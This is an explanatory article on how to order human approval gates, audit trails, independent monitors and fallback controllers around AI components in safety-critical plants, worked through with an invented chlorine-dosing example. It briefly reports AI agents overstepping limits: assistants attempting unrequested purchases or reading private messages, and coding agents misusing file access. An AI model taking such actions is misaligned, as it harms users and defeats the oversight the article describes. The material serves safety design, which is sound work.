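# Human approval, audit trails and AI models in safety-critical systems: how to design and order them

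## What approval gates, audit trails and AI components do

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include aircraft, nuclear reactors and ventilators. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) adds train brakes, traffic lights and water treatment. Many of these systems now contain AI models, which predict faults, advise operators and sometimes adjust equipment directly. The models usually come with two safeguards, a person who must approve what the model proposes and a record of what happened. How much protection these safeguards give depends on how engineers connect them to the model, and in what order.

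No safety-critical system is perfectly safe. The National Academies define risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is, and call a system safe once its risk falls below what society will tolerate. That risk can be very low. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Machine-learning components are far from that level of safety. The National Academies found that they have significant error rates, partly because sensors capture only some of the situation and partly because learning from data is inherently statistical. Designers of the rest of the system therefore have to assume that the model will sometimes be wrong.

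### Hazards and safe states in an example plant

Safety engineers distinguish between a harm, the dangerous condition that leads to it, and the cause of that condition. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), the manual for one method of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case external conditions. A chemical plant releasing toxic gas is in a hazardous state even when the wind keeps the gas away from people. A leaking valve is one possible cause of that state.

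In this invented example, a model proposes how much chlorine a water plant should add. The chlorine level is 2.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L), the upper limit is 4.0 mg/L, and the level can rise by at most 0.05 mg/L a minute, so reaching the limit takes at least 40 minutes (2.0 ÷ 0.05). The hazard is water leaving the plant with more than 4.0 mg/L of chlorine. The *STPA Handbook* recommends inverting the hazard to get a constraint, which here is that the plant must keep chlorine at or below 4.0 mg/L. Nobody can list every cause in advance, but this constraint applies whether the problem starts in a probe, a pump or the model.

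A safe state is one that operators can put a system in, and keep it in, without causing harm. For most machines, that means off. *Fault tolerance*, a reference page from the industrial safety equipment maker Pilz, describes loss of power as the safe state of today's safety controls, and as the right choice only where stopping is safe. Stopping the chlorine pump at the water plant is unsafe because the chlorine level falls and germs survive. The plant's safe state is the pump running at a fixed, known setting, with no further changes from the model.

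### The AI component, the gate and the record

An AI component is the trained model together with the settings, prompts and data connections it runs with. The definition includes these because a fault in any of them can produce a bad proposal even when the model is good. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) takes the same view of agents, which are AI programs that use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It describes an agent as a model operating inside a "harness", the surrounding software that controls which data reach the model, which tools it can use and which of its actions need approval. An engineer who changes the harness therefore changes the AI component, even if the model stays the same.

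The AI model in an industrial plant is often a predictive model rather than a chatbot. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies in several countries, places predictive models close to the equipment and large language models mostly in the business offices. It adds that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. The fictional waterworks uses a predictive model, which takes in readings and proposes a dose.

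An approval gate is a point at which a proposed action cannot go ahead until an authorised person, the reviewer, has decided on it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) tests whether a system has a gate by asking whether it produces any output without the person's contribution. The paper applies this test to an older scale of automation levels. At level 5, the computer acts if the human approves. At level 6, it acts unless the human objects within a limited time. The levels are adjacent on the scale, but only level 5 has a gate, because if the operator has left the room, a level 5 system does nothing and a level 6 system goes ahead.

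A compulsory signature is a gate by this test, even if the reviewer gives it little thought. The definition covers how the system works, not how well the reviewer does the job.

An audit trail is the ordered, protected record of inputs, outputs, decisions, actions and effects. The *audit trail* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, requires the record to be sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events from inception to result. A list of approvals does not meet that standard because it omits the information the reviewer had and what the equipment did after the approval.

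### Approving, watching and checking afterwards

The reviewer at an approval gate can stop any single action before it does harm, provided they can tell a bad action from a good one. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, call the ability to detect failures the basic requirement of all oversight. They write that having a person approve a decision the computer has already settled gives the process a "veneer of human oversight". *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisational pressure can turn review into confirmation, and that a recorded review is then little evidence that anyone could have stopped the harm.

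At an approval gate, even an alert reviewer sees only the actions the model proposes, so the gate doesn't catch a failure to act. If the river becomes polluted and the model proposes nothing, the reviewer has nothing to approve and the chlorine level falls.

Approval gates also slow work down. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one liable to become rubber-stamping as the volume grows. It also calls such approval "impossible by construction" for agents on long tasks, which is too strong. Zhou and colleagues describe a mode of the coding agent Claude Code in which the user must approve every tool call. People can work this way, but they lose much of the speed they wanted from the agent. This delay is not a problem for a plant that changes its chlorine dose a few times a day.

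A watcher is in a different position, because the action goes ahead unless the watcher intervenes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) breaks the work into monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening, and the watcher has to do all four before harm occurs. In the water plant, an alarm at 3.0 mg/L would leave at least 20 minutes, which is probably enough for someone in the control room but may not be enough for someone on call at home. Other systems leave no time to intervene. In an example from Baum and Laux, a car brakes by itself in an emergency, and the driver is present but cannot correct the braking as it happens. CISA urges caution over AI that directly influences control because problems can escalate before operators know of them.

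According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the European Union's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to spot anomalies, interpret outputs, override or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

An auditor checks the AI's work afterwards. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), tutors read the logs of students' chats with an AI and gave feedback on its answers. This feedback can improve the next answer, but it comes too late for a student who has already read a wrong one. How much the delay matters depends on whether the harm can be reversed. A bank that discovers a fraud late can often still reverse the payment, as Manheim and Homewood point out, but a waterworks cannot recall water that people have drunk.

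They also suggest a rough measure of how well any such supervision works, which is coverage × detection × remediation. If an auditor reads half of the entries, spots 60 per cent of the errors in them and can correct 80 per cent of those, the auditor corrects 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24 per cent, of all errors. Reading every entry would raise that to only 48 per cent.

The auditor differs from the other two in whether the check comes before the effect, not in how many hours pass first. Baum and Laux note that a periodic review still counts as prevention if the results don't take effect until it is done. Suppose the plant held treated water in a tank until someone had checked the day's record and tested a sample. That person would arrive hours after the dose but could still keep bad water out of the pipes.

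One person can hold several of these positions at once. In the car that Baum and Laux describe, the driver must confirm each lane change, can override the route, and can adjust the sensitivity of the emergency brakes beforehand. When an event is too fast to watch, a human can influence it only by setting such a limit in advance.

### Two kinds of order

Designers who combine these parts have to choose two orders. The first is the order of events for a single action: the model proposes it, software checks it against the limits, a person decides whether to approve it, the system records the decision, the action runs, and a measurement confirms its effect. The second is the build order for the project, which sets out which parts must exist and work before the model gets any authority, and how that authority grows.

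In established practice, work starts well before any model is built. In the National Academies' steps for a functional safety assessment, the standard review of how a system could fail dangerously, hazard analysis comes first and design comes fifth. A practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described similar caution later on. Speaking about the energy industry, they wanted humans in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human".

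A plant can install its components in the wrong order and still operate them in the right one. If its engineers add the audit trail six months after the model goes live, every later dose change may follow the proper sequence, but the trail will have no record of the first six months.

### One dose change from proposal to confirmation

At 14:00 the chlorine level in the fictional plant is 2.0 mg/L. Hot weather is on the way, and chlorine breaks down faster in warm water.

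1. **14:00, proposal.** The AI component forecasts the loss and proposes enough extra chlorine to raise the level by 0.4 mg/L, to 2.4.
2. **14:00, limit check.** Separate software takes the current level from a second probe, adds the proposed rise and compares the result with the limit. 2.4 is below 4.0, so the proposal goes on to the reviewer. A proposal that failed would stop at this point and take up none of the reviewer's time.
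3. **14:03, decision.** The reviewer looks at the forecast, tests a sample of the water by hand, finds 2.0 mg/L and approves.
4. **14:03, record.** The system writes down the proposal, the readings behind it, the reviewer's name and the decision. It does so before the pump changes, so that no dose change can exist without an entry.
5. **14:04, action.** The pump controller raises the feed by the approved amount.
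6. **14:20, confirmation.** The level could not have reached 2.4 before 14:12, since 0.4 ÷ 0.05 is 8 minutes. Both probes now read 2.4, and the system adds that to the record. A reading of 2.0 would have meant that the command never took effect.

Suppose dirt on the AI component's probe makes its reading stick at 1.2 mg/L while the true level is 2.0. The *STPA Handbook* treats this kind of error, in which a controller's internal model of the process doesn't match reality, as a standard way for accidents to happen. An example is a car whose controls register Park while the car is in Reverse. The AI component is aiming for 2.4, so it proposes adding 1.2 of chlorine. The limit check adds this to the 2.0 from its own probe, gets 3.2 and passes the proposal. The reviewer tests the water by hand, finds 2.0 instead of the 1.2 given in the proposal, and rejects it. The chlorine level stays at 2.0,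 and a technician can compare the two figures in the record to see which probe needs cleaning.

Without the approval gate, the pump carries out the model's first proposal. After at least 24 minutes the level is 3.2, but the fouled probe still reads 1.2, so the model proposes adding another 1.2. The limit check calculates that this would raise the level to 4.4 and refuses it. People drink water with more chlorine than intended, though within the limit. With the gate but no audit trail, the reviewer rejects the proposal and no harm is done that afternoon. But the probe stays dirty, and the next shift receives the same proposal with no sign that a colleague has already rejected it. If the level later went wrong, an investigator could not tell whether the cause was a fouled probe, a faulty model, a careless approval or a pump that ran too fast. Without the limit check, safety depends entirely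 on the reviewer. If the reviewer approves both proposals without testing the water, the level passes 4.0 after as little as 40 minutes, on its way to 4.4, and the audit trail contains two valid approvals.

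## Limits, monitors and fallback around the AI component

The limit check in the water plant adds two numbers and compares the sum with a third, so engineers can test it thoroughly, which they cannot do with the far more complex model it constrains. Since the 1990s, control engineers have used this difference to let a complicated component run a dangerous machine, as long as something simple enough to trust can still take over in time.

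The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Simplex was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on critical equipment and update control software while the equipment was running.

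Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. Bubble sort is slow, but programmers can prove it correct. Suppose they also have a faster program that nobody can prove correct. Sha's design lets the fast program reorder the list but not add, delete or change anything in it. A simple routine checks whether the result is in order, and a timer checks whether it arrives on time. If either check fails, bubble sort sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, and would be even if a person did the fast program's sorting by hand.

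A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because nobody can tell at 14:00 whether an extra 0.4 mg/L of chlorine is the best dose for the afternoon. Sha's monitor therefore checks only whether the simple controller could still recover the system after the command. It rejects any command that might prevent that recovery and allows all others, including mediocre ones.

The idea is now known more broadly as runtime assurance, because the protection comes from checks made while the system runs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a case from May 2016. A student F-16 pilot over the Arizona desert passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning sounded, and the instructor, watching from another jet, called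 three times for the student to recover. During the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The unreliable component in that case was a human. Runtime assurance works the same way whoever or whatever is in control, so engineers don't have to verify the monitor again each time they change the model. Hobbs and colleagues caution that the method is no substitute for having some confidence in the main controller.

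### From sensing to handing back control

The standards organisation ASTM published F3269, a runtime assurance standard for unmanned aircraft, in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers runtime assurance as an alternative to proving a complex function safe before flight. Its parts are easy to apply to the water plant.

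Each cycle starts with the readings. The standard includes an "input manager" that tests data before the safety parts use it. Chlorine can rise by at most 0.05 mg/L a minute, so if a probe reads 2.0 mg/L and then 3.0 mg/L a minute later, at least one reading is wrong. The AI component then proposes a dose, which the limit check accepts or rejects.

The limit check covers only proposals, so the plant also needs a check on the water. Together the two checks form an independent monitor, a mechanism that is simpler than the AI component and separate from it. The monitor checks the plant against its safety envelope, the range of conditions it must not leave. *ASTM F3269*, an account by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard, allows for both types of check. The water check catches problems that no proposal would reveal, such as a pump that runs too fast. It also catches a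 model's failure to act, which an approval gate misses.

When the chlorine level crosses a set point, the monitor transfers control to the fallback controller, a simpler, well-tested way of running the system. In the example plant, the fallback is a rule that predates the model. It adds chlorine when the second probe reads below 2.0 mg/L and cuts back when the probe reads above that. If that probe fails too, the pump switches to its fixed setting, the plant's safe state, and stays there until someone arrives with a test kit. Nobody has to approve the switch to the fallback, because an approval gate would delay the plant's emergency response until a person answered.

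A safety-critical system can refuse one of the AI model's proposals or, more drastically, take control away from the model. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, call these steps shielding and switching. They suggest shielding against a single bad action and switching when the assumptions that justified using the model no longer hold. Under this design, even a very capable model has authority only while the monitor's conditions are met.

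A model can also fail by no longer sending messages, because its server has crashed or the network is down. With Sha's timer, the fallback controller takes over if no valid message arrives by the deadline. The AI component therefore has to send a message even when it proposes no change, or a crashed model would look the same as a working one with nothing to propose.

At some point the model gets control back. Nagarajan and colleagues warn about "chattering", in which control flips rapidly between the two controllers. If the monitor switches away from the model at 3.5 mg/L and hands control back at 3.49, a model reading a dirty probe could push the level over 3.5 again within a minute. Waiting until the level is below 2.5 would slow the cycle down, but the probe would still be dirty. It is better to also wait until a technician has found the cause.

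### Calculating the switching point

The monitor has to act some distance before the limit, because a system can still be within its limits when it is too late for the fallback to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no brakes could stop it in time.

For the water plant, that distance takes one line of arithmetic. In the worst case the chlorine level passes the switching point and keeps rising at its maximum rate while the monitor detects the problem and the fallback responds. The rise during that time must not carry it past the limit, so:

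switching point = limit − maximum rate of change × (detection time + response time)

The second probe takes a reading every 2 minutes, and the monitor waits for another reading to confirm the first, so detection takes up to 4 minutes. It can take another 6 minutes for the pump to slow down and for the chlorine already in the pipe to arrive. That makes 10 minutes, so the switching point is 4.0 − 0.05 × 10 = 3.5 mg/L.

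The switching point is right only if the figures used to calculate it are right. If the probe can read 0.1 mg/L too low, the switching point must drop from 3.5 to 3.4 mg/L. If the plant installs a stronger pump that can raise the level by 0.08 mg/L a minute, it must drop from 3.5 to 3.2 mg/L. If an engineer fitted that pump and left the monitor at 3.5 mg/L, chlorine could reach 4.3 mg/L before the fallback took effect.

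Too little chlorine is also dangerous, so the lower limit needs its own switching point. If the level must stay above 0.5 mg/L and can fall by at most 0.02 mg/L a minute, the monitor should switch at 0.5 + 0.02 × 10 = 0.7 mg/L.

The formula also shows whether a person is fast enough to be the fallback, a role that ASTM allows a human to fill. Suppose detection and response together take 35 minutes because the operator is on call at home. The switching point would be 4.0 − 0.05 × 35 = 2.25 mg/L. On a hot day the plant aims for 2.4 mg/L, so the monitor would take control from a model that was working correctly.

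In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to self-driving cars. A simple laser-based detector checks the car's machine-learning system for missed obstacles. It is certain to detect an obstacle only if the obstacle is tall enough for its distance, meaning *y* ≥ *kx* + *b*, where *y* is the height, *x* is the distance, and *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the detection method. Bansal and colleagues use this condition to derive the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

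### Why the monitor must be independent

Suppose the AI component fails unsafely 0.001 times an hour, or about once every six weeks, and the monitor misses 1 per cent of those failures. Harm then occurs 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times an hour, or about once every eleven years. This multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the AI component has failed than at other times.

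Now suppose that 5 per cent of the AI component's failures also stop the monitor from working. All of those cause harm, as do the 1 per cent of other failures that the monitor misses. The share of failures that cause harm is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, so harm occurs 0.0000595 times an hour, or once in just under two years. That is about six times the earlier rate. Cutting the monitor's miss rate for the other failures tenfold, to 0.1 per cent, would reduce the rate of harm by only about 14 per cent, whereas halving the number of failures that also stop the monitor would reduce it by about 42 per cent.

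Engineers call these common-cause failures, and a shared sensor is the most obvious source. In the earlier example of the dirty probe, the limit check caught the second bad proposal only because it used a different probe. If it had used the dirty one, it would have calculated 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 and passed the proposal every time, while the true level rose past the limit. Adding a second probe of the same make in the same pipe only partly solves the problem, because the same dirt can coat both.

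Reliance on a single sensor also contributed to the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the nose down based on that sensor's reading alone. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) calls the crashes an egregious example of poor safety requirements, because the developers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

The AI component and the monitor may also share a power supply, a network, a processor or a wrong number in a specification. Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, and that the simple component always runs on time. One of Sha's projects builds the safety controller directly into a chip, where faults in the operating system cannot affect it.

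Safety standards generally prohibit a monitor from using machine-learning outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that this is stricter than necessary. They prove that the monitor must not use anything that feeds into the component it checks, since one fault could then corrupt both. But the laser-based monitor in their car may use the machine-learning system's lane detection, because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other.

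This borrowing makes the monitor less effective when both functions fail together. If a fault passes along each link in the system half the time, their formulas give a 75 per cent chance of a dangerous result with no monitor, 50 per cent with an ordinary one and 62.5 per cent with one that borrows lane information. Their guarantee also assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car.

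A monitor may need to be almost entirely independent of the AI component it checks. In commercial aviation, Hobbs and colleagues explain, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours. If the AI component failed once in a thousand hours, the monitor could miss no more than one in a million of those failures to meet that standard. It would be very hard to show that shared causes make both fail that rarely. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot simply assume independence, even when separate teams have built the two components. They think such diversity probably makes a system much safer but does less to help anyone prove it.

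### The 2025 guidance for industrial plants

Water plants, power stations and factories run on operational technology, the computers and networks that control physical equipment. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI, published voluntary guidance on using AI in these systems. They tell operators to consider first whether an established tool would do the job. The test, according to NSA (2025), is whether AI has clear benefits that outweigh the risks.

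The guidance favors designs in which the plant pushes data out of the control network to the AI system, without giving the AI system standing access to that network. An attacker who took over the model's server would then have no standing access through which to reach the pumps. The simplest way to follow this advice is to have the model only make recommendations, which a person reads and enters by hand. In the example plant, approved doses go to the pump controller automatically, so the design needs a narrow channel back into the network. The limit check belongs on the plant's side of that channel, where an attacker who controls the model cannot alter it.

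Operators should also set thresholds for returning to non-AI control, either conventional automation or manual operation. The 3.5 mg/L switching point is one example. Other thresholds can be based on the model's performance. The plant might revert if the model's forecasts were wrong by more than 0.3 mg/L for a whole day, even if the water was still safe. The guidance leaves each operator to calculate the figures.

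The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, partly for safety and partly because AI may respond too slowly. If AI does change control logic directly, they want operators to use safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the system's state to set points at which a person can intervene.

The guidance warns against letting large language models make safety decisions because they can produce plausible but false information, and an operator may act on it. Models have improved since that warning, which weakens the argument but doesn't remove it, because a model can be right much more often and still be impossible to verify. Zheng and colleagues (October 2026) accept language models in vehicles and drones, but only to generate proposals that other software checks. This is compatible with the guidance because the simpler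 software still makes the safety decision.

CISA and its partners also note that adding AI gives a plant new ways to fail. Operators should cover these failures in their emergency procedures and include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI system. They should first test the AI system away from live equipment, and log its decisions under its own identity.

### Systems that cannot stop

A water plant can return to its old way of working fairly easily because conditions there change slowly. An aircraft in flight needs continuous control, so its fallback has to be able to fly it. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller and a secondary one that uses the simpler control laws of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

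F3269 makes this a general rule. As Nagarajan and colleagues explain, the designer must show that, in every condition where the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function can keep the system safe. Where either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation in those conditions. The recovery function may perform less well than the complex one, but the protective parts must meet the assurance level required for the job of the function they constrain. A monitor built to a lower level around a flight-critical AI component would therefore not comply.

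In the standard's examples, the fallback depends heavily on the setting. In one, a self-learning autopilot is backed up by an automatic recovery function, and then by a pilot who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. In another, the German Aerospace Center's design for a cargo drone ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, so that it does not fly over a populated area, where people underneath would make ending the flight unsafe.

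### False alarms and lost skills

A monitor can also switch when nothing is wrong. The water plant's monitor reads its probe every 2 minutes, which makes 262,800 readings a year. If it acted on single readings and one in 10,000 was falsely high, it would switch needlessly about 26 times a year, compared with about 9 real failures of the AI component at the rate assumed above. About three out of four switches would be false alarms, and operators would have good reason to stop taking them seriously. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events.

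Waiting for a second reading filters out most momentary glitches. It adds 2 minutes to the detection time, so the switching point is 3.5 mg/L rather than 3.6. It doesn't help with a lasting fault, such as a probe that has drifted upwards and always reads high.

Some needless interventions come from a cautious design rather than a fault. In an earlier system that Bansal and colleagues build on, the monitor treats the whole field of view as the car's own lane, so it brakes to a full stop even for an obstacle in the next lane. Their version uses lane information to brake only for obstacles in the car's own lane. It releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. They also propose sending the machine-learning system the constraint it violated and letting it try once more before the monitor overrides it.

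*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses the same problem for mobile robots with several backup controllers. As conditions change, the system works out where each backup could still recover the robot, and it switches between backups where that is safe. The main controller can then stay in control over a wider range of conditions. The system stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

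It is harder to tune how cautious a monitor should be when the monitor relies on machine learning. The National Academies give the example of a driver assistance system designed only for motorways in daylight and good weather. If the system uses computer vision to check for fog, that check will make mistakes too. The designers have to find a setting that catches almost every departure from the permitted conditions without too many false alarms.

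If a person has to take over after a switch, they may be out of practice. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Suppose the water plant's fallback is a control-room operator who used to correct the dose within 6 minutes but now needs 16. With 4 minutes for detection, the total is 20 minutes, so the switching point should be 3.0 mg/L. If it is still 3.5 mg/L, the level could reach 4.5 mg/L before the operator gets it under control. Nobody would notice the slower response in normal running, so the plant needs timed drills. CISA recommends training staff to keep up their skills and to check AI outputs against other evidence, including their own senses.

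### Tasks without a clear envelope

All these methods require someone to write down what "safe" means. For chlorine, the definition is a pair of numbers. Zheng and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "select a safe landing site" has no precise meaning until someone specifies its context and assumptions, and that for many open-ended tasks even writing a specification is difficult. The National Academies see the same problem in computer vision, where it is unclear how to state formally that an image contains a car.

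Wrong limits are a serious problem because even a perfect monitor will enforce them. Bloomfield and Rushby report that the software failures behind modern aircraft accidents came from safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard. None of the accidents resulted from a failure to verify that the software met its requirements. They expect getting the requirements right to be harder still for general-purpose AI models, since the developer usually doesn't know where customers will use them.

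One partial solution is to limit the AI component's physical effects and leave its task open-ended. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a protection system can guard a nuclear reactor using a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without a detailed model of the core. Similarly, a water company could give an AI agent the open-ended task of cutting its electricity bill, and the chlorine limit would still be 4.0 mg/L.

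That works only if instruments can measure the harm in time. Sha describes a hospital pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers and must be safe whatever the patient does. A limit on the dose can prevent an overdose, but it cannot detect that a nurse has loaded the wrong drug. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) adapts the Simplex idea to AI agents that propose changes to cloud infrastructure, where the same difficulty arises because a change can be technically valid and still be a mistake. Its gate can enforce the procedure for admitting a change, but the judgement that the change is safe is still probabilistic. Such a check can be useful, but it lacks the guarantee that made the simple controller worth trusting, so the case for also having a person decide is stronger.

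## Which actions should wait for a person

Human approval takes up a reviewer's time and delays the action, so engineers have to choose which actions require it. The choice depends mainly on how much harm an action could do, whether anyone could undo it, how far it lies outside the system's past experience, and whether a person has time to judge it.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose letting automated rules handle AI agents' low-risk, reversible actions. A person would review any action that is high-impact, irreversible or novel, that reaches outside the organisation, or in which the system has low confidence.

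### Severity, reversibility, novelty and time

In the water plant, a dose change that moves the chlorine level by 0.1 mg/L can do little harm, so the plant could record it without requiring approval. But ten such changes in the same direction add up to 1.0 mg/L, so the exemption needs a limit on the total change since the last approval, such as 0.3 mg/L.

Designers can sometimes make an action reversible instead of requiring approval for it. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of AI coding agents misusing their access to files. In 40 per cent of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not recover everything. They built a file system that holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, much as the water plant keeps untested water in a holding tank. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted users less often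 than the usual approval requests did, and the agents succeeded just as often. The file system can't undo the leak of a password.

A model is least reliable in conditions that its training data did not cover, which is a reason to have a person review the actions it proposes in them. Some of these conditions are easy to detect. For example, if the warmest river water in the training data was 24°C, software can send any proposal made above 24°C to a person. This kind of check would miss a pollutant that no probe measures.

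The time available for review limits what an approval gate can do. Suppose the chlorine level is 2.0 mg/L and starts rising at its maximum rate of 0.05 mg/L per minute, and the model proposes cutting the dose. The level will reach the monitor's upper switching point of 3.5 mg/L in 30 minutes. An approved cut takes 6 minutes to work, so the reviewer has 24 minutes to approve it. If the level falls at 0.02 mg/L per minute instead, it will reach the lower switching point of 0.7 mg/L in 65 minutes. With the same 6-minute delay, the reviewer has 59 minutes to approve a higher dose.

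*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, requires this calculation. For each kind of action sent to a person, the designer must state how long the situation stays reversible and keep the review queue short enough to fit within that time. Without such a time limit, the paper argues, escalation "is not human oversight; it is deferred autonomy". For actions too fast for anyone to judge, such as emergency braking, designers can still only set limits in advance.

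### A model of reviewer fatigue

Even with these criteria, a reviewer can receive more actions than one person can handle. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated the effect on a guard for AI coding agents, software that gives each proposed action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a person. Turan tested the guard on 125 actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking.

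The simulated reviewer's reliability is the chance of catching a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of reviews so far, and on *C*, the number the reviewer can do before tiring:

reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.6 at the 45th. From the 65th onwards it stays at 0.2, so the reviewer catches one dangerous action in five.

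Turan then varied the threshold. The fewest dangerous actions got through when the guard escalated 64 per cent of all actions (80 of 125). At that setting 42 per cent of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 57 per cent when the guard escalated everything. Under full escalation, the reviewer makes the last 61 decisions at the lowest reliability. At 64 per cent, only the last 16 decisions are made at that level, though the guard lets 45 actions run without review. A reviewer with a capacity of 50 did best when the guard escalated 72 per cent of actions.

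This is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, and Turan says that the result follows from that assumption. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers from fatigue, even after a night's sleep, so the 64 per cent figure is no guide to staffing a control room. The reasoning behind the figure is more useful, namely that an extra review is worth having only if what it is likely to catch outweighs the attention it takes from other reviews.

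Even rested reviewers may disagree. Turan had a language model label the same actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. If human reviewers differ anywhere near as much, a plant needs written approval criteria as well as rested staff.

### Approval rates among working reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined real reviews of AI-written code submitted to open-source projects. It covered 11,429 reviews by 400 people over about seven months and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The average number of comments fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews.

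Better code could explain part of this. The companies behind the agents updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They do have some evidence that better code isn't the whole explanation. Approval depended more on how many reviews a person had done than on the date, but if better code were the cause, approval should have depended more on the date. Approval of human-written code in the same projects also fell over the period. The fall in comments is weaker evidence than Yu and colleagues suggest, because reviewers also have less to say about good code. Some habituation seems likely, but the study can't show how much.

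It also shows that approval can be slow without being careful. The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to code waiting in a longer queue.

### Letting users write the rules in advance

If repeated approval wears people down, they could instead decide in advance what to allow. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this on 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of emails, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which the day's tasks required. The other 7, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

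One group approved or denied every action. For another group, an AI model had reviewed the actions beforehand. It allowed 8 and referred 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. The remaining participants set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

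| | Approved every action | AI review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People with their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved everything (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the AI-review group, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The required actions nearly always went ahead in all three groups. Writing rules cut the number of requests but did not reliably save time.

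The rules did little because most of them left the decision to the user. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Across the 35 participants there were 245 cases of overreach. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, "allow" rules let 15 through, and "ask" rules sent 199 back to the user, who approved 133. Users therefore explicitly approved about 90 per cent of the overreach that went ahead. For private information, a "never" rule would have blocked only overreach, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

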